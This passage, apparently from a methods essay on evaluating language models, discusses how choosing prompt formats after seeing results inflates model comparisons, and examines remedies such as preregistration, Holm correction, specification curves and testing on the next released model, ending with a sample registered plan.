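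The released fine-tuned versions still did worse when the models reasoned at length on questions from the same two tests. The Qwen version scored 75.8 percent and its starting model 82.4 percent. Missing answer lines explain part of this gap, because 22.9 percent of the fine-tuned model's replies lacked one, compared with 0.5 percent of the starting model's. Among replies that had the line, the gap was 4.0 points, but that figure compares the models on different sets of questions. Missing lines can't explain the 9.5-point deficit for the fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's NemotronH, because only 1.8 percent of its replies lacked one.

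Kirouane and Petrocheilos therefore had good reason to withdraw the claim that fine-tuning destroyed an ability. But they haven't shown that the deficit in long answers was a measurement error, and they trained these models to reason at length in Greek. They work for the company that released the models, so the change of format removed a result unfavorable to their employer. In their favor, they published both commonsense figures and also withdrew the claim that their model led by 29.8 points. Asking new questions under both prompts would help but wouldn't account for the variation between training runs. They calculate that reliably detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 runs per condition.

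## Fixing the format in advance, and what else guards a comparison

Kirouane and Petrocheilos already knew which result their letter-only prompt would remove when they had to judge whether it corrected a fault. An evaluator can make much of this judgment beforehand by writing down which prompt format the comparison will use and which faults would justify changing it. Preregistration means putting such a plan in a dated public record before collecting the data. Medical researchers have long registered clinical trials, and psychologists adopted the practice after many published findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 2026) reports that preregistered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This fits the idea that registration reduces selection, though researchers may also register different kinds of studies.

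### What each remedy removes

In the earlier example with ten formats, an evaluator who publishes model A's largest lead over an equally good rival overstates A's advantage by 5.5 points on average. The table shows how much of this overstatement remains under other procedures.

| Procedure | Average excess, in points |
|---|---|
| Publish the largest of the ten gaps | 5.5 |
| Publish the largest gap, with a significance test corrected for ten formats | 5.5 |
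| Rerun the winning format on new questions | 3.8 |
| Register the winning format, then run it on new questions | 3.8 |
| Register the winning format, then run it on a new pair of models | 1.9 |
| Publish the median of all ten gaps | 0 |
| Register a format before seeing any results | 0 |

Registering a format in advance prevents an evaluator from choosing it after seeing the results, but only if the evaluator has no earlier data on the same models. An evaluator who registers the format that won a pilot does no better than one who reruns that format without registering it. The figure for new models assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a format's effect on the gap between the old pair of models and its effect on the gap between the new pair. If the two effects were unrelated, the excess would disappear.

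Repeating a test on new questions doesn't expose a prompt fault that is present in every call. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, describe an automated search for better settings whose gain held up on a second set of questions. An audit later found that in every call, the program had been sending the model the reference answer to the question as an earlier assistant turn. Checking the inputs and comparing each prompt's token count with the intended count revealed the mistake. When Xu and Chen deliberately introduced faults one at a time, replication reproduced the distortion in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, although in 7 of those 9 this followed from the design itself.

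Correcting for multiple tests limits false positives. When there is no real difference, a test at the 5 percent level still has a 5 percent chance of finding one. With two independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 percent, and with ten it is about 40 percent. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is a little less strict. With five tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

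*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tests whether models leave out more when a patient asks a medical question than when a doctor does, and uses Holm's method to correct for multiple comparisons. The p-values for five models were 0.002, 0.003, 0.014, 0.032 and 0.150. The first three were below their Holm limits of 0.010, 0.0125 and 0.017, but 0.032 was above its limit of 0.025. The correction therefore reduced the number of models with a significant difference from four to three.

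This kind of correction doesn't shrink the published gap, and it helps less when formats really favor different models. In the ten-format example, A has a 77 percent chance of a significant lead in at least one format. Dividing the 5 percent threshold by ten lowers that chance only to about 46 percent, because many of those leads are real in the format that produced them.

A specification curve shows the gap under every defensible setting, so the evaluator can't hide the less convenient ones. Vaccaro made one for anchoring, the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has just seen. Across 2,430 combinations of model, system prompt, question and other settings, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Vaccaro points out that a researcher could pick three models from different families and report that all three showed a humanlike bias, which readers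 would take for a robustness check.

Someone still has to decide which settings are defensible. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, object that researchers can choose the set as freely as they choose a single format, so stable results within it are weak evidence about the settings they left out. To address this, Vaccaro proposes registering the whole set and the rule for combining the results, then reporting all of it. This stops researchers from dropping settings afterward, but two groups could still register different sets and reach different conclusions.

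### Testing the next model to be released

A registered plan normally protects a study because the researcher writes it before the data exist. Once a language model is available, anyone can produce the data in minutes, so readers can infer little from a plan's date about what its writer had already seen. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose using a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher finalizes the procedure on current models, registers it with a definition of which future models are eligible, and runs it on the first eligible one released afterward. A prompt that the researcher picked because it gave the desired result on current models may not do so on the new one.

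Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on PARKing, not on comparisons between models. PARKing is Kosch and Feger's term for adjusting a prompt until the model's output supports the researcher's hypothesis. Thomas and colleagues built two labeling tasks in which the supposed effect was absent. In one, models judged whether AI or a human had written each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, when presumably none were AI-written. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. A configuration counted as a successful hack if it labeled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or the second day as lower in at least 53 percent of the pairs.

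Thomas and colleagues ran 11 configurations on 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some configurations changed the prompt, for instance by adding labeled examples or hinting at the desired answer. Others changed the sampling settings or put ten items into one prompt. The researchers registered their plan on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model released after that was xAI's Grok 4.20, six days later. They also tested five later models as a follow-up.

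| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful hacks, all models | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, failed on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Successful hacks on GPT 5.4, the last model before registration | 1 | 6 |
| Of these, failed on Grok 4.20 | 1 | 5 |

In the registered test, six of seven hacks failed on the new model. GPT 5.4 came out shortly before the registration and wasn't on its list of earlier models, but using GPT 5.3 instead makes little difference. It gives five hacks, and all five failed on Grok 4.20.

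These failure rates need a baseline, because any configuration can pass the mark by chance. In the published tables, 24 percent of all usable food-diary results passed. Among configurations that had just passed on one model, 27 percent passed on the next, so the search gave almost no advantage. For the reviews, the figures were 12 and 26 percent. Much of that difference came from prompts containing ten reviews, which kept passing on three successive models.

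The 53 percent threshold is also low. With 100 pairs, a one-sided test needs 59 percent for significance, and a model that answered at random would reach 53 percent about 31 percent of the time. Only 2 of the 44 food-diary hacks reached 59 percent. Thomas and colleagues chose the lower threshold to detect small shifts, but many of their hacks were probably due to luck. Their results are good evidence that committing to the next model takes away much of the benefit of a search, but weaker evidence about how often a hack with a large, significant effect would carry over.

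The protocol adds a short delay. Someone who registered on a random day in the period Thomas and colleagues studied would have waited a median of about ten days for the next model. When the researchers resampled the diaries to create a real effect, the next model detected it about as often as a second measurement with the same model did. Waiting for a newer model isn't enough without committing to a configuration first, because the search can be repeated on the new model. At least one of the 11 configurations succeeded on four of the six models released after the registration.

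The protocol suits claims about models in general, such as that chat training makes models worse at predicting people's decisions. An evaluator could register the formats and test the next base model that a developer releases with a chat-tuned version. The wait could be much longer than ten days, since many developers keep their base models private. The new model's chat template also isn't public yet, so the evaluator can't register the exact prompt and has to register a rule instead, such as using the developer's published template without a system message.

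A hospital choosing between two existing models can't use the protocol, because testing their successors wouldn't show which of the two is better. A developer who wants to know whether last month's training helped can't use it either. Both can still pilot the format on other models, register it before running the models they care about, and use questions that nobody has run yet.

### How plans work out in practice

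Registration lets readers see where a study departed from its plan. *IatroBench* scores models' replies to 60 medical scenarios from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. Gringras predicted that each of six models would have a median score above 0.5. In the main analysis, which treats every reply as a separate observation, all six pass. Gringras also reports the registered analysis, which averages the scores for each scenario and excludes empty replies. In that analysis, five models pass and GPT-5.2 does not (p = 0.08).

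The rule for empty replies also determined the direction of one model's result. Gringras compared omission scores when a patient asked about a case and when a doctor did. GPT-5.2 gave 18 empty replies among those scored, 17 of them to doctors, and each received the worst possible score. With these replies included, GPT-5.2 appears to leave out more for doctors, by 0.52 points. The registered analysis excludes them, and there it leaves out more for patients, by 0.41 points, the same direction as the other five models. An evaluator could defend either treatment, since an empty reply is useless to a doctor but may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. If Gringras had chosen between them after seeing the results, readers would have had good reason to distrust the choice.

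Gringras departed from the plan in other ways. The registration specified the bare question, but the models also received the system message "You are a helpful AI assistant." Of the 785 scores behind the main results, 540 came from a pilot run that the registration had excluded. A table in the appendix compares the registered analyses with the actual ones. This disclosure is valuable, but results based mostly on pilot data aren't the confirmatory test that Gringras registered.

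In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) made it much harder to change a test unnoticed. Zhang asked three models to work out the laws of unfamiliar worlds, including one where force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration. Before collecting data, Zhang put the predictions, prompts, pass criteria and judging scripts for each world in a file and computed its SHA-256 hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the file does. An automatic check compares the file with its hash at every update. If Zhang later finds a flaw, the corrected version gets its own hash, the change is reported with any results that use it, and the original is kept.

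To guard against unreliable scoring, the plan also requires a person to review every disagreement when two judge models disagree on more than 25 percent of the replies for a world. A hash can show that nobody has changed a file, but not what its writer ran beforehand. It also doesn't prove when the file was made, so a date from an outside registry is useful.

Xu and Chen didn't fully follow a similar safeguard in the last of their four preregistered studies. They had promised to record hashes of the exact text of every prompt before one stage of testing, but they saved the hashes as each test ran instead. At first they disclosed this as a change that affected nothing. After they had seen the results, a review by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, found that under their own rules any departure from a registered procedure made every claim descriptive. They accepted this and reran the analysis. All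 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but the five of twelve claims that had met their criteria lost that status.

The penalty seems too harsh for a fault that changed no prompt or answer. Researchers can avoid this by stating in the plan which departures cancel a claim, such as a changed prompt, and which require only a note. Xu and Chen acknowledge that they adopted the stricter reading after they knew the results, but that reading weakened their own findings, so it is hard to see it as selection in their favor.

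### Objections to registering a plan

Vaccaro proposes a registration template for experiments that treat AI models as participants, for example in economic games. Researchers use it to record the exact model version, the full text of every prompt, the sampling settings, and the rules for refused or malformed replies. They must also say which analyses test a hypothesis and which explore the data. Vaccaro wants conferences and journals to ask authors whether they registered their study and, if not, why, and wants funders to consider making registration a condition of support.

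According to Vaccaro, ordinary benchmarks carry less risk because fixed questions and standard metrics leave evaluators fewer choices. But Vaccaro may underestimate the effect of prompt format. On *AcuityBench*, two models were 22.3 points apart in one format and 2.7 points apart in the other, on the same cases.

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of experiments on language models worsens the bias from choosing a prompt after seeing the results. The expense of recruiting people discourages researchers from trying hundreds of variations, but nothing discourages them from trying hundreds of prompts. Vaccaro is replying to Horton, Filippas and Manning, who wrote of registering experiments that cost a dollar and take 30 seconds that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Publishing the code for the final run lets anyone rerun the experiment, which some say is enough, but it doesn't show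 which prompts the researchers tried and dropped.

Pilots are harder to deal with, because a researcher can explore widely and then register whatever worked. In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many prompts and models they tried and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. They can lie about this, although a false record is riskier than silence. Even an honest answer only warns readers about the inflation from selection without removing it. Evaluators can do better by piloting on models outside the comparison, or by keeping the scores hidden and checking only for unreadable replies.

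A researcher could also register many plans privately and cite the one that succeeded. Thomas and colleagues note that the registry AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate submissions, and that the Open Science Framework makes registrations public after an embargo.

A fixed plan may also work badly when models change. A company may update or withdraw a model halfway through a study, or the plan may contain a mistake, as when Han and Kim's registered limit of 200 tokens cut off many replies. Researchers usually deal with this by registering conditional rules. Vaccaro's example is to lengthen the context by 500 tokens if accuracy in a pilot falls below 20 percent. Thomas and colleagues registered a rule to skip any model if more than half its outputs were invalid, which excluded Gemini 3 Pro Preview from both tasks. If an unforeseen problem comes up, researchers can depart from the plan as long as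 they say so and explain why. They can report a surprising result as exploratory and register a new study to confirm it.

Official guidance is still developing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations, which may change, so an evaluator who follows it should record the version used. The European Union's code of practice includes an elicitation standard, but a developer could meet it and still choose which format to report after seeing the results.

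### A plan for comparing a base model with its chat-tuned version

The plan below is for a hypothetical study of whether chat training changed a model's accuracy on science questions. The developer has released the weights of both the base model, B, and the chat-tuned model, T. T answers without a separate block of reasoning.

| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Earlier data | Three layouts tried on a different pair of models; no runs of B or T |
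| Questions | 2,000 four-option questions that the pilot did not use |
| Primary format | Plain for both models, with five worked examples |
| Second format | T's chat template for both models, with the same examples as earlier turns and no system message |
| Scoring | The most likely of the four option letters, for both models in both formats |
| Main result | T's score minus B's in the plain format, with a 95 percent interval |
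| Also reported | All four scores, the gap in the chat format, and the interaction, with intervals |

The plain format is primary because the study is meant to measure what training changed, and B can complete plain text without having learned any conversation markers. This format is more likely to handicap T, so a lead for B would need support from results in the chat format. An evaluator who wanted to know how well T serves its users would make the chat format primary instead.

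Scoring by likelihood keeps the method the same in both formats, but the plan has to specify which token counts as each letter in each format. If one model is right and the other wrong on 40 percent of the questions, the gap between their scores has a margin of error of about 2.8 points.

The study has one main test, so that test needs no correction for multiple testing. An evaluator who would claim an effect if either format showed a significant gap is running two tests and should use the 2.5 percent level for each. An evaluator who would claim an effect only if both formats showed a significant gap in the same direction can use the 5 percent level for each, because requiring both makes a false claim less likely.

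The rule for faults applies before anyone sees the scores. A colleague who doesn't know which model is which reads 50 complete prompts for each model and format, and checks the token counts against the intended text. The colleague also records the total probability each model assigns to the four letters. If the average is below 50 percent for either model in either format, the team looks for a mistake in the prompts. If they find one, they correct it for both models, rerun that format and publish both the original and the new results. If they find none, they keep the result and report the low average beside it.

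The plan also fixes the wording for different outcomes, with the numbers left blank. The table fills them in with examples.

| Outcome | Wording |
|---|---|
| T clearly leads in both formats, and the interaction could be zero | "T scored higher in both formats, by 5 points in plain text and 6 in chat." |
| T clearly leads in plain text only, and the interaction could be zero | "T scored 4 points higher in plain text. The chat result neither confirms this nor shows that the format matters." |
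| T clearly leads in both formats, but by different amounts | "T scored higher in both formats, but its lead was 4 points in plain text and 12 in chat." |
| Each model clearly leads in one format | "T scored 4 points lower in plain text and 6 points higher in chat. We make no general claim about which is more accurate." |

If the two formats disagree, the abstract has to include both results, even though only one of the formats was primary.
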